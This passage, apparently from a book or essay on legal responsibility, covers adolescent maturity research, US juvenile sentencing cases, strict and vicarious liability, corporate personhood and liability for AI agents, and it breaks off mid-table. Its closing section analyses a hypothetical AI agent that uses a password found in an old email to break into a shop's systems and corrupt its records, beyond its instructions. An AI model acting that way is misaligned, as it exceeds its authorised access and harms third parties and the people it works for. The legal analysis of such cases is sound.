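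Both studies also used the Tower of London, but Icenogle and colleagues timed the first move and counted it towards psychosocial maturity, whereas Folker and colleagues counted perfectly solved puzzles as a measure of executive function. The line between the two kinds of maturity therefore depends partly on how researchers score a task. *Psychosocial maturity and institutional confinement from ages 15–22* (Chen, Chiciu and Geleto, 2026), a study of 1,336 serious young offenders, divides psychosocial maturity into temperance, responsibility and perspective, which are roughly self-restraint, self-reliance and the ability to take a wider view.

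Some evidence puts cognitive maturity later than sixteen. In *A canonical trajectory of executive function maturation from adolescence to adulthood*, Tervo-Clemmens, Calabro and colleagues (2023) combined four American datasets covering 10,766 people aged 8 to 35 and seventeen tasks. They argue that the fixed-shape curves used in most earlier studies cannot show exactly when development levels off, so they used flexible curves and checked at every tenth of a year whether performance was still changing. Performance changed quickly between ten and fifteen and slightly between fifteen and eighteen, and it reached the adult level between eighteen and twenty.

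The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because in both, most of the improvement is over by the mid-teens. The choice between sixteen and nineteen depends mainly on how small a remaining difference one is willing to ignore.

There is less good evidence on how psychosocial maturity changes in the same people over time. *Pathways to honesty*, a longitudinal study from late 2025, reports that psychosocial maturity and resistance to peer influence both rose between ages 14 and 26, but at a slowing rate. This agrees with a cross-sectional study in eleven countries, cited by Folker and colleagues, in which self-regulation levelled off between 23 and 26.

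*Psychometric Challenges in the Measurement of Constructs Underlying Criminal Responsibility* (Shang, Fu and colleagues, 2022) reports quite different results from a Chinese survey of more than 3,000 students aged 11 to 19. On a five-point scale, the average self-control score fell from 3.9 at age 11 to 3.2 at 15 and recovered only to 3.5 at 19. Empathy hardly changed with age. The researchers conclude that the capacities behind criminal responsibility do not simply grow with age, and they recommend raising the minimum age for it.

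The recommendation does not seem to follow from these figures, since the eleven-year-olds rated themselves highest. A simpler explanation is that the students were rating themselves, and older students have more occasion to notice weak self-control. An eleven-year-old's parents may decide when he goes to bed, while a fifteen-year-old may have to put down his phone to study for an exam. The survey is therefore weak evidence that self-control declines, but a good reason to be wary of conclusions about maturity that rely on questionnaires.

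### Differences between people of the same age

Averages also don't show how much children of the same age differ. In *Introducing an adolescent cognitive maturity index*, El Damaty, Darcey and colleagues (2022) tried to measure these differences. They recruited 141 children in the Washington, D.C., area and tested them in three rounds, at ages 11 to 14, 13 to 16 and 14 to 18. In one task, the children pressed a button for every letter except Q. In others, they bet on a wheel of fortune, named the emotion on a face, and chose between up to ten dollars now and ten dollars later.

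A statistical model used these results to estimate each child's inhibitory control, risk-taking and handling of emotion, and then predicted the child's age from those estimates. The Cognitive Maturity Index is the gap between the predicted age and the real one. A boy who has just turned fourteen but performs like the average child of fourteen years and ten months is ten months ahead.

The predictions came within about ten months of the children's real ages. The correlation between predicted and real age was 0.71, so age and performance shared about half their variation (0.71² ≈ 0.5). The rest reflects both real differences in development and noise, such as the effect of a bad night's sleep before the test. The model would probably predict age less accurately between seventeen and nineteen, when average scores barely change from year to year.

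Boys in advanced puberty scored lower on the index than others of the same age, with weaker inhibitory control and more risk-taking. *Ultrasonic bone age fractionates cognitive abilities in adolescence* reports that among teenagers of the same age, those with more mature skeletons had better working memory and processed information faster. These results could both be true, because memory and speed belong to cognitive capacity, whereas the boys in Washington did badly on tasks closer to psychosocial maturity. A physically advanced boy might be ahead of his classmates in cognitive capacity and behind them in psychosocial maturity. This is only a guess, however, because the two studies measured physical maturity differently.

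### What a line at eighteen gets wrong

When the law uses age to decide who counts as mature, age is an easily checked proxy for maturity, which is hard to check. Any proxy will misclassify some people, and how many depends on which ability matters, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Consider a hypothetical group of 100 seventeen-year-olds and 100 nineteen-year-olds whose maturity is known exactly. In self-restraint, 40 of the seventeen-year-olds and 60 of the nineteen-year-olds have reached an adult level. In calm reasoning, 90 of the seventeen-year-olds and 95 of the nineteen-year-olds have. A legal age of eighteen treats all the seventeen-year-olds as immature and all the nineteen-year-olds as mature, while a legal age of sixteen treats all 200 as mature.

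| Ability that matters | Legal age | Mature, but treated as immature | Immature, but treated as mature | Misplaced out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-restraint | 18 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Self-restraint | 16 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Calm reasoning | 18 | 90 | 5 | 95 |
| Calm reasoning | 16 | 0 | 15 | 15 |

With these numbers, eighteen is a slightly better line than sixteen for self-restraint, though it still misclassifies two people in five. For calm reasoning, sixteen is much better. No single age suits a rule that depends on both abilities.

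The totals count both kinds of mistake equally, but one is usually worse than the other. A seventeen-year-old who is ready to borrow money but not allowed to has to wait a year, while a nineteen-year-old who is allowed to borrow before being ready could spend ten years paying off the debt. A legislator who cares more about the second mistake can reasonably choose a later age, even if it misclassifies more people.

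If a test of self-restraint gave the right answer for 70 people in every 100, it would misclassify 60 of the 200, compared with 80 for the birthday rule. But a defendant who would gain from seeming immature could fail the test on purpose, whereas a court can read a date of birth off a certificate. The Cognitive Maturity Index would not serve as such a test either, because it predicts a child's age, not whether the child is ready for anything in particular.

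### The same sixteen-year-old, twice

In the maturity studies, sixteen-year-olds do about as well as adults when they have time, information and advice. An example is a sixteen-year-old boy with a torn knee ligament whose surgeon gives him two weeks to choose between an operation and six months of physiotherapy. He reads about both, asks what happens if the operation fails, and talks to his mother before choosing physiotherapy.

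On Friday night he is in a car with three friends outside a petrol station. One of them has a knife and says the cashier is alone. They want him to hold the door, and he has perhaps twenty seconds to answer. If someone had asked him that morning whether robbing a petrol station was wrong, he would have said yes and given good reasons. In the car he is excited and afraid of looking like a coward, and he goes along.

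Some experimental evidence suggests that the company matters. In a driving game described by Mercurio and colleagues, teenagers took more risks when their peers were present, while adults drove much the same either way. A brain-imaging study of 28 teenagers aged fifteen to seventeen found more activity in regions that process rewards when peers were present during risky choices, but little difference in regions involved in self-control. This suggests that friends make the risk more attractive without reducing the capacity for self-control. That matters for the boy in the car, because giving in to a stronger temptation is different from being unable to resist it. But the imaging study is too small to settle which of the two happens.

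Icenogle and colleagues use this contrast to propose two legal ages. The lower, perhaps sixteen, would apply to decisions in which time pressure, strong emotion and coercion are unlikely to impair judgment. The higher, eighteen or older, would apply where immaturity could affect the decision. They add that developmental science should inform the law but not dictate its age limits. *Does Recent Research on Adolescent Brain Development Inform the Mature Minor Doctrine?* applies similar reasoning to medicine. It argues that people aged fifteen and over are as mature as adults when they are calm and away from their peers, as patients typically are. It therefore defends the mature minor doctrine, which lets some minors make their own medical decisions.

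The proposal supports setting different ages for different purposes, but not the ages that countries use now. Americans can generally get a driving licence before eighteen but cannot buy alcohol until twenty-one. Psychosocial immaturity is dangerous in situations like driving with friends at night, so by this reasoning driving should have one of the higher ages.

A harder problem is that legal categories do not neatly separate calm decisions from heated ones. A sixteen-year-old who has just learned that she has cancer may have to choose a treatment while terrified. The boy in the car might have planned the robbery for a week, alone in his bedroom, and then the maturity gap would have little bearing on his case. The situation in which the person decided is what matters, and a legal age can account for that only roughly.

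### Why an unfinished brain is not enough

Twenty-five is a doubtful age for brain maturity, although people often cite it and infer that anyone younger is less responsible. Mercurio and colleagues report that the frontal lobe, which is involved in planning and inhibition, finishes maturing at around thirty. *Topological turning points across the human lifespan* (Mousley, Bethlehem and colleagues, 2025) analysed scans of 3,802 people, from newborns to ninety-year-olds, using twelve measures of how the brain's connections are organised. It found that the overall direction of change shifts at around ages 9, 32, 66 and 83.

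Individual measures of the brain's network give still other ages for maturity. Global efficiency, which reflects how short the paths between regions are, peaks at about twenty-nine. *Multiscale brain development across the human lifespan*, a 2026 review, gives the same age. The separation of the network into a dense core and a sparse periphery is greatest at twenty, and the average strength of connections is still increasing at ninety.

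Even an agreed age would not settle who is responsible. An argument from brain development must connect a feature of the brain to an ability that matters for responsibility, such as foreseeing harm or resisting an impulse. Otherwise, the argument that a nineteen-year-old thief is less responsible because her brain is thirteen years from its next turning point would also partly excuse a surgeon of thirty-one who falsifies patients' records, and hardly anyone would accept that. Shang and colleagues say that researchers still need to do more work to establish links between brain features and such abilities.

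Brain scans add little where psychologists can measure an ability directly. If a nineteen-year-old plans ahead and resists pressure from her friends as well as a forty-year-old does, the fact that her brain is still developing is no reason to hold her less responsible. If she does not, her behaviour will show it. Brain research can still help explain why teenagers who reason well take foolish risks when they are with others, and it makes the behavioural findings more credible. Mercurio and colleagues accept that brain research gives no exact age for legal purposes, although they would rather raise the age of criminal responsibility than lower it.

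Behavioural tests compare young people with the average adult, but about half of all adults score below that average and are still considered responsible for what they do. So the lower self-restraint of fourteen-year-olds does not by itself show that they have too little to be held responsible for a theft. How much self-restraint is enough depends on what it is fair to expect of people as well as on how they score.

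## Why is a young offender blamed less than an adult?

Two cousins, one fifteen and the other thirty, rob a corner shop together. Both threaten the cashier, and they split the money equally. A court convicts them both but gives the boy a much shorter sentence, and most people would agree with it. The reason is not obvious. If the boy did not know what he was doing, or could not help it, the court should have acquitted him. If he knew and could have stopped himself, he seems to have no more excuse than his cousin.

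People usually explain a young offender's shorter sentence by saying that teenagers are less mature. Studies support this on average, at least for self-restraint, but an average difference does not automatically reduce anyone's blame. The legal scholar Stephen Morse (2020), in *Against the Received Wisdom*, points out that the difference must be relevant to responsibility and large enough to justify different treatment. Courts often mention impulsiveness in favour of teenagers, for example. But an impulsive adult has no defence on that ground, and Morse says that he would not normally get a shorter sentence for it either. Anyone who thinks a teenager deserves leniency for being impulsive has to explain why an equally impulsive thirty-year-old does not. Morse's earlier paper, *Immaturity and Irresponsibility*, concluded that data about teenagers cannot settle how responsible they are without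 a moral theory of responsibility.

### What the US Supreme Court decided

At seventeen, Christopher Simmons abducted a woman from her bedroom, bound her with duct tape and threw her off a bridge. Missouri sentenced him to death. In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishments forbids executing anyone for a crime committed before eighteen.

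The U.S. Supreme Court reserves the death penalty for the most culpable offenders. It concluded that nobody can reliably classify a juvenile as one of them, because juveniles are less mature and more reckless than adults, give in more easily to pressure from other people, and have less settled characters. That conclusion is weaker than the claim that every juvenile deserves less blame than an adult would for the same crime. A seventeen-year-old might be as blameworthy as the worst adult, but judges and juries would make too many mistakes in identifying such a person.

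Seven years later, in *Miller v. Alabama* (2012), the Court held that life imprisonment without parole may not be mandatory for someone who killed before turning eighteen, and that the judge must be free to choose a lesser sentence (Markham, 2021, *Case Summary*). In 2016 the Court applied *Miller* to people already in prison and suggested that only juveniles "whose crimes reflect permanent incorrigibility" could receive life without parole. Some lawyers took this to mean that a judge first had to find the particular offender beyond reform.

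Brett Jones, who had killed his grandfather at fifteen, argued that a judge must find a young offender incorrigible before imposing life without parole. In *Jones v. Mississippi* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument six to three. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that the judge must have discretion to impose a lesser sentence but need not make a separate finding of incorrigibility. According to Education Week (2021), Justice Sotomayor accused the majority of gutting the earlier cases. She thought a judge must decide whether the crime came from "transient immaturity" or "irreparable corruption".

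*Jones* did not change the ban on executing young offenders. In murder cases, it reduced the Court's answer to a procedural requirement that a judge be able to give weight to the offender's youth, without having to reach any particular conclusion about it.

Incorrigibility is a forecast that a boy will not reform, so it is a strange way to judge how much blame he deserves. If two fifteen-year-olds commit the same murder in the same state of mind, and only one will be harmless at thirty, that is a reason to release him earlier, but it does not make what either of them did better or worse.

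### Wrongdoing and responsibility

The American philosopher David Brink (2019), in *The Moral Asymmetry of Juvenile and Adult Offenders*, gives an answer that is about blame. He holds that punishment should be proportional to what the offender deserves, and that desert has two ingredients:

D = W × R

W is how wrong the act was, and R is how responsible the offender was for it. If either is zero, the offender deserves no punishment. A judge may never punish offenders more than they deserve, but may punish them less if that would do some good.

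Brink works out what responsibility (R) consists of by looking at excuses. He assumes that people are responsible for exactly those wrongs for which they have no excuse, so each excuse that courts accept shows something that responsibility requires. The two main kinds of excuse in criminal law are insanity and duress.

The forty-year-old man who burned down his neighbour's house had the excuse of insanity. Suppose he believed that the neighbour was pumping poison gas into the street and that only a fire would stop it, so he could not see that burning the house was wrong. Another man might know it was wrong but be too ill to stop himself. Both lack what Brink calls normative competence, the ability to recognise moral and legal norms and follow them.

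A bank manager who opens the vault because a gang is holding her daughter still has normative competence. She knows she is helping to commit a robbery, and she would refuse if her daughter were safe. But she lacks situational control, which is a fair chance to act on her own judgment without wrongful interference by others.

Brink argues that responsibility requires both conditions and nothing else. *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility* (Brink and Nelkin, 2013) had already developed the idea behind them, that it is fair to punish people only if they had a fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong. The arsonist and the bank manager are both adults, but neither had that opportunity, so adulthood does not guarantee responsibility. On this account, age matters only because children acquire normative competence gradually.

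Brink counts the ability to resist peer pressure as part of normative competence. The boy outside the petrol station may partly lack this ability to act on his own judgment while his friends are watching. His fear of looking like a coward is not duress, because he still had a fair chance to refuse. If his friend had threatened him with the knife, that would have been duress, and a man of forty would have had the same excuse.

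People can have more or less normative competence, so we can drop the assumption in the puzzle about the two cousins that the boy is either responsible or not. The fifteen-year-old may have enough competence for a court to convict him and still have less than his cousin, in which case he deserves a smaller punishment for the same robbery. Brink's account also suggests a reply to Morse's question about the impulsive adult. The man deserves some leniency too if he really is less able to restrain himself, but he has no excuse if he can and doesn't bother to. Courts that refuse this leniency presumably worry that defendants could easily fake the difficulty.

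### Trying a child as an adult

In an invented example of the formula, the adult's responsibility is 1, the fifteen-year-old's is 0.6, and W is 2 for shoplifting, 20 for robbery and 100 for murder.

| Crime | Wrongdoing (W) | Adult deserves (R = 1) | Fifteen-year-old deserves (R = 0.6) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoplifting | 2 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Robbery | 20 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Murder | 100 | 100 | 60 | 40 |

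The pattern does not depend on the exact figures, since nobody can measure responsibility that precisely. With these figures, a boy who commits murder still deserves three times as much punishment as an adult who commits robbery, even after the reduction for his immaturity. The gravity of the crime affects only W. Murder is far worse than shoplifting, but committing it does not make a boy any more mature.

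American legislators, however, have often chosen to treat young offenders as adults. Juvenile courts traditionally deal with offenders under eighteen, seal their records and give them shorter sentences. But in 1978 New York allowed prosecutors to try thirteen-year-olds in adult court for murder. California voters went further in 2000 and required adult trials for murder and some sexual offences from the age of fourteen. Brink reports that most states adopted some rule automatically sending young offenders to adult court, usually for violent crimes.

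Legislators who write such rules count the gravity of the crime twice. It has already raised W to 100, and they then use it as a reason to treat R as 1, so the boy faces a punishment of 100 when he deserves 60. The mistake would hardly matter for shoplifting, where the discount is only 0.8, but states have withdrawn the discount for the crimes where it is largest.

The way a grave crime was committed can still be evidence about responsibility. If a boy planned a murder for a month and hid the weapon, that suggests more self-control than a stabbing in the middle of a fight. But this evidence comes from the planning rather than the seriousness of the crime, and shoplifting can be planned too.

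The formula is also compatible with some laws that depend on how serious the crime is. Sweden now sentences fourteen-year-olds, but only for the most serious crimes. If a fourteen-year-old's responsibility is 0.5, he deserves a punishment of 1 for shoplifting and 50 for murder, and a legislator might reasonably think that a punishment of 1 is too small to justify a trial. The Swedish government did not make this argument, and the argument would support only a sentence fit for someone half as responsible as an adult.

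*Immaturity, Normative Competence, and Juvenile Transfer* (Brink 2004) defended separate treatment for juveniles charged with major crimes, but Brink later came to doubt that a seventeen-year-old should be treated more leniently than an adult for murder or torture. It takes little moral insight to see that these acts are wrong, so an older teenager's responsibility for them might be close to an adult's.

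That is true of recognising the norm, but normative competence also includes following it. The maturity studies suggest that seventeen-year-olds have much more trouble with restraint than with reasoning. A boy who kills in a rage may know that killing is wrong. Brink's exception therefore seems right mainly for crimes committed calmly, such as the one Simmons committed after recruiting two younger boys to help him.

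Juvenile courts raise another difficulty because, under the traditional rule as Brink describes it, a juvenile sentence ends when the offender comes of age. Someone sentenced for murder at fourteen can serve at most four years, while someone sentenced at seventeen and a half can serve only six months, even though the older offender is more responsible. Brink proposes a blended sentence, in which a mature teenager serves a juvenile term until eighteen and then a limited adult one.

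### Yaffe's argument from the vote

Gideon Yaffe, a professor of law, philosophy and psychology at Yale, rejects the idea that young offenders should be blamed less because they are less mature. In *The Age of Culpability* (2018), he accepts that teenagers are less mature on average and that this can affect how culpable they are. But he is certain that *every* child, even Simmons, deserves leniency, and that doesn't follow from a fact about the average teenager.

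Yaffe uses an example about boys and girls to challenge the view that young offenders deserve leniency because they are immature. Suppose that girls mature about two years earlier than boys. A law that was lenient to boys until eighteen and to girls until sixteen would then classify offenders more accurately than one age limit for everybody. The Irish Times' *Would lowering voting age justify being tougher on under 18s?* quotes him as saying there is every reason to think that sixteen- and seventeen-year-old girls resemble nineteen- and twenty-year-old boys in the relevant ways. Yaffe thinks such a law should be "laughed out of contention", but he argues that anyone who defends leniency on grounds of maturity has to take it seriously.

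Yaffe's own explanation is that children cannot vote. Like many philosophers, he holds roughly that a person is culpable when he fails to notice, weigh or act on the reasons against what he does, and that the worse the failure, the more culpable he is. Yaffe then argues that a criminal court should consider *legal* reasons, the ones that exist because of the law, and that these are weaker for people with less say over the law. The fifteen-year-old can go on marches and write to politicians, but he cannot vote, so the legal reasons against robbery are somewhat weaker for him than for his cousin. Because he disregards weaker reasons when he robs the shop, his failure is smaller and he deserves less punishment.

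Yaffe compares this to a tiddlywinks club whose members choose how much to pay, up to $100, and have more say over the rules the more they pay. The club decides that everyone must wear a bow tie to meetings. Yaffe thinks a member who pays very little and comes without one can fairly say that he had only a weak reason to obey.

The comparison is persuasive largely because the rule is the only reason to wear a bow tie, whereas people have reasons not to rob apart from the law. Douglas Husak, who reviewed *The Age of Culpability* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objects that everybody has the same overwhelming moral reasons not to murder, and that the law adds nothing to them. If Simmons had been able to vote, his reasons not to kill the woman would have been exactly as strong. Morse adds that nearly all the crimes juveniles are prosecuted for are wrong whether or not the law prohibits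 them.

Brink also objects that if the boy has weaker reasons not to rob the shop, then his robbery is less *wrong* than his cousin's, even though the cashier was no less frightened of the boy. In terms of the formula, Yaffe has lowered W when he should have lowered R.

Yaffe's best answer is that the state needs more than a moral wrong before it may punish anyone. Suppose a country's criminal law does not yet cover rape within marriage. A husband who rapes his wife there does something terrible, but Yaffe holds that it would be morally wrong for the state to punish him, because no law prohibited what he did. If Yaffe is right, moral reasons cannot be all that matters in a criminal court. Husak doubts that the husband would have a moral complaint, and adds that even if he did, it would not follow that a new law gives husbands an extra reason not to rape their wives. The second objection seems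 stronger. Yaffe's example suggests that a prohibition has to exist before the state may punish, but not that it weighs less for people who cannot vote.

Yaffe must also explain why children have no vote. If the vote were all that mattered, giving it to eight-year-olds would make it fair to sentence them as adults. Yaffe replies that children should not have the vote, because parents are entitled to influence their children and would in effect have more say than other adults. Brink and Morse prefer a simpler explanation, that eight-year-olds lack the judgment and experience to vote. If that is the reason, Yaffe's account of why children are blamed less also depends on their immaturity.

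Neither Brink nor Morse finds different age limits for boys and girls as absurd as Yaffe does. Brink would take them seriously if there were good evidence that girls are ahead of boys in every relevant respect, but he thinks there isn't. Even then, he says, the long history of discrimination against women might be reason enough to keep one age for everybody. Morse points out that English law already takes sex into account. Since 2010, someone who killed after losing self-control may be guilty of manslaughter rather than murder if a person of the same sex and age, with normal self-restraint, might have done the same. Morse also reports that only one student in his seminar shared Yaffe's conviction that every child must get leniency. That sample is small and unrepresentative, but Morse's complaint is that Yaffe offers no evidence for the conviction.

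### Judging each young offender individually

If blame depends on maturity, and people of the same age differ in maturity, a court could try to assess each young offender. Morse proposes this for crimes that endanger people, such as homicide, robbery and serious sexual offences. The court would start from a strong presumption that the defendant's rationality is underdeveloped and that he deserves leniency. If the prosecution showed that he was fully responsible, he would get the full sentence. Everyone under eighteen who committed a less serious crime would get leniency automatically, because a mistake in those cases would do less harm.

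The presumption that England abolished in 1998 led to odd acquittals when evidence was lacking, and Morse's proposal would face the same problem. He concedes that the relevant capacities are much harder to test than intelligence, and that judges' intuitions about them are unreliable. But an error would matter less, because his presumption affects only the length of the sentence. A mature seventeen-year-old who wrongly benefits from it may still spend years in prison.

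Brink would let a judge send some sixteen- and seventeen-year-old offenders to adult court, but nobody younger. He thinks it is worse to punish too much than too little, and that precocious teenagers are hard to identify. Morse also raises the possibility of less leniency for graver crimes, to protect the public. Public protection may justify that, but desert does not, for the same reason that desert does not justify adult trials for the gravest crimes.

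Morse offers an argument he does not accept himself, for readers who share Yaffe's conviction about every child. The argument is that people need time to try out their own ways of weighing reasons and find out which they can stand by before they can be fully responsible, and that nobody under eighteen has had enough time, however clever they are.

Morse's example is Patty Hearst, a nineteen-year-old heiress whom a radical group kidnapped in 1974. She joined her captors and soon took part in a bank robbery. Morse assumes, for the sake of argument, that the group had brainwashed her and that very little time passed before the robbery. She was rational, and nobody was threatening her in the bank, so neither insanity nor duress applies. If she still deserves some leniency, it may be because she had not lived with her new values long enough to make them her own.

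The example is somewhat difficult for Brink's account, because Hearst appears to have had both normative competence and situational control. Brink could say that the brainwashing had damaged her ability to see that the robbery was wrong, much as JoJo's upbringing damaged his. Otherwise, readers who would be lenient to her need to add a condition for responsibility about how people acquired their values. Morse would give neither Hearst nor Simmons a lighter sentence.

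### A mature minor, an immature adult and a tourist

Imagine three people who each commit a robbery in Ohio. The first is a seventeen-year-old girl who is as mature as most adults in every way that matters. The second is a twenty-five-year-old man with the self-restraint of a typical fifteen-year-old. The third is a thirty-five-year-old Canadian tourist who is fully mature but cannot vote in the United States.

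| Robber | Brink | Yaffe | Morse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mature girl of seventeen | Leniency, unless a judge finds that she is as culpable as an adult | Leniency | Leniency, unless the prosecution proves that she is fully responsible |
| Immature man of twenty-five | Some leniency | None for lack of a vote, but perhaps some for immaturity | Some, if his rationality is substantially diminished |
| Canadian tourist | None | None, because he cannot raise the objection | None |

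Yaffe's theory fits the girl's case best, because she has no vote however mature she is. But if she lived in Austria, where people can vote from sixteen, she would lose that argument for leniency, and she would have no other because she is as mature as an adult. Yaffe's theory therefore seems to deny her leniency there, even though he calls it morally intolerable to deny leniency to a precocious child.

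Responsibility comes in degrees, so if the boy deserves leniency because of weak self-restraint, the immature man does too. Brink accepts this and would reduce the man's sentence in an adult court, although he notes that mandatory minimum sentences often prevent it. Yaffe can agree, because he does not deny that psychological differences affect culpability. But he would then be using immaturity to explain leniency for adults, which makes it less clear why leniency for children needs a different explanation.

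A tourist has less say over American law than an American teenager has, so Yaffe's argument seems to imply that the tourist deserves an even lighter sentence. Yaffe (2020), in *Legal Reasons, Legal Desert, Legal Culpability*, says that visitors and immigrants cannot raise this otherwise valid objection to their punishment, because people who choose to enter a country accept its laws. Brink replies that a state could just as well declare that anyone who commits a crime, juveniles included, thereby accepts the adult penalty. That reply seems a little hasty, since the tourist could have stayed at home and the teenager did not choose where to be born. But Yaffe's appeal to consent does not cover everyone without a vote. A woman of twenty-five whose parents brought her to Ohio as a baby, and who never became a citizen, did not choose to come, yet few people would think she deserves a lighter sentence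 for robbery than a neighbour who can vote.

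## Can the law hold something liable that is not a responsible agent?

The argument over young offenders is about how much punishment a person deserves. Courts also spend much of their time on a different question. When a horse runs into a car, somebody has already suffered a loss, and the court has to decide who will bear it. It may order someone to pay who did nothing wrong. It may also order a company to pay, although a company has no feelings and never grew up. So the law can hold something liable without first showing that it is a responsible agent, and it does so every day. Whether it should treat AI agents this way depends on what such liability is for. (AI agents are AI systems that take a goal and carry out steps towards it with tools, with little or no human direction at each step.)

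### Paying for harm without being at fault

Most claims for damages depend on fault. Teresa Mullin lost hers because the court did not think her friend had been careless with the ruler. Under strict liability, a defendant has to pay for the harm even if he took every reasonable precaution. *Product liability*, an editorial in the newspaper DT Next, gives the example of a tiger that bites a neighbour. You are liable because you own the tiger, however well you trained and guarded it.

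England has a rule like this in the Animals Act 1971. Anyone who keeps an animal of a dangerous species is liable for the damage it does, with a few exceptions, such as when the victim accepted the risk. The keeper of an ordinary animal is liable only in some circumstances, but can be liable without having been careless. In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), something frightened a couple's horses and they escaped from their field onto a main road, where one collided with a car and badly injured the driver. The trial judge found that the couple had fenced the field properly. The House of Lords still held them liable, by three votes to two, because the couple knew that horses bolt when they panic and that a bolting horse is likely to do severe damage.

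Nobody blamed the horses, and the judges did not blame the couple, but the result makes sense on other grounds. The driver needed compensation and had no part in the decision to keep horses near a main road. The couple could buy insurance, which spreads one large loss over many people who keep horses. Strict liability also gives people a reason to consider whether they should keep horses there at all, because they have to pay for every accident. If they had to pay only when their fences were bad, they would have a reason to mend the fences but less reason to move the horses.

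English law treats children differently from animals. A father does not have to pay for his fourteen-year-old daughter's carelessness merely because he is her father. But if she keeps a cobra and he is the head of her household, the Animals Act makes him a keeper of it too, and he may have to pay if it bites someone. A plausible reason is that his daughter, unlike the cobra, can answer for some of her own conduct.

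Employers are also liable for many wrongs that their employees commit at work, under what is called vicarious liability. In 2016 the UK Supreme Court held the supermarket chain Morrisons liable for a petrol-station attendant's attack on a customer, which the company had neither wanted nor expected. But in 2020 the court held that Morrisons was not liable to staff whose payroll data an auditor had put on the internet, because he was pursuing a private grudge and not doing his job.

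Employers choose and train their employees, profit from their work, and can usually afford to pay damages or buy insurance. Vicarious liability therefore compensates victims and gives employers a reason to supervise. It does not require the employer to be at fault, but it normally requires that the employee committed a wrong. A person is therefore still at fault, and this requirement will matter for AI agents.

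### The company as a legal person

Morrisons could be a defendant because a company is a legal person. As Chesterman (2020) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, a company can typically own property, make contracts, borrow money, sue, and face criminal charges. Legal theorists disagree about why. On the fiction theory, a company is a person only because the state chooses to treat it as one. The US Supreme Court took this view in 1819, when it called a corporation "an artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law". On the realist theory, a company is a real entity before the law recognises it, and some realists think it is also a moral person.

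Legislators and judges mostly follow the fiction theory. Temples in India and a river in New Zealand also have legal personality, so states evidently grant it to some things that no one could blame.

A company's assets and debts are its own. The bootmaker Aron Salomon turned his London business into a company in 1892. He held 20,001 of its 20,007 shares, and his wife and children held the other six. When the company failed, its liquidator tried to make Salomon pay what it owed. The House of Lords ruled in 1896 that he did not have to, because the debts belonged to the company.

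Legal personality gives someone with a claim against a business a defendant with its own assets, but it usually stops the claimant from reaching the owners' assets. Shareholders' limited liability therefore leaves some of the loss with victims, whereas strict liability moves losses away from them. Legislators accept this because limited liability encourages people to invest in risky businesses. Chesterman mentions two safeguards. Companies must warn the people they deal with by including a label such as "Ltd" in their names, and courts can sometimes disregard the company and hold liable owners who have abused it.

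### When an AI agent does the damage

Suppose a trucking firm in Ohio tells an AI agent to find out why a furniture shop has not paid its bill. The agent finds a password in an old email, logs into the shop's computers and corrupts its order book while searching it, which costs the shop $100,000. Nobody at the firm told the agent to do this or knew about it.

The shop cannot sue the agent, which owns nothing and is not a legal person. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's survey of the field, draws on the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of the American law on acting for other people. The *Restatement* treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. Vicarious liability does not strictly apply, because the program is not an employee and owes nobody a legal duty. But this puts the firm using the program in a worse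 position, because Morrisons escaped liability for its auditor on the ground that he was pursuing his own ends, and a firm cannot easily say that about a tool.

Air Canada's website chatbot gave a passenger wrong information, and the airline argued that the chatbot was in effect a separate entity, responsible for its own answers. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and held the airline to what the chatbot had told the passenger. In California, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), a statute now stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, though they may still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm.

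The shop's best claim is probably negligence. Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, discussed such claims at an event reported in *Panel* (Keith, 2026). The shop would have to show that the firm owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and so caused a legally recognised loss. It might also sue the agent's developer for selling a defective product, if a court accepts that an AI system is a product. In 2025 a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company go ahead. Rieke said that in all these claims the lawyers are "coming for your company" and not for the model.

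The federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is hard to apply to the example. It lets people sue over unauthorised access if they have lost at least $5,000, but the access must be intentional, and nobody at the trucking firm intended it.

Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own* describes a way round this problem proposed by Daniel Gervais, a law professor at Vanderbilt, and John Nay of Stanford. Courts already attribute employees' intentions to companies, so under their proposal courts could also treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional and attribute it to the people or companies behind it, without making the agent a legal person. A court would consider how far the agent departed from its instructions, whether it kept going when it met obstacles, whether its makers designed it to win people's trust, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and how risky the setting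 was.

The agent in the example strayed far from its instructions and kept going when it met a password prompt, so a court that used these factors might well find intent. Such a finding seems acceptable if it only helps the shop get its money back. In a criminal trial it would be hard to defend, because the firm would be convicted on the basis of an intention that no human had. The speakers at the Washington event warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent did something unlawful.

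### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines would create a "responsibility gap". We normally hold people responsible for what a machine does because they can predict and control it. If the machine changes its own behaviour by learning, neither its maker nor its user can fully predict or control it. Matthias concluded that it would be unfair to blame either of them, and blaming the machine would make no sense.

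Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. He imagined a weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned the army that it would sometimes attack the wrong target, the officer who sent it out did not choose the target, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow thought somebody must be responsible for deaths in war, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong. He compared them to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but too young to bear full responsibility.

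The gap looks smaller if one asks about kinds of failure and not about particular acts. The owner of a nervous dog cannot predict whom it will bite, but he knows that it may bite someone. Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, replies along these lines in a paper that The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who’s to blame for a rogue AI* summarises. He follows responsibility through five layers of human choice. In the trucking example, with some more invented details, they might look like this:

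| Layer | What people decide | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | What the system should optimise | The developer rewarded finished tasks, however the agent finished them |
| Training and alignment | Data, architecture and feedback | The feedback never discouraged the use of other people's passwords |
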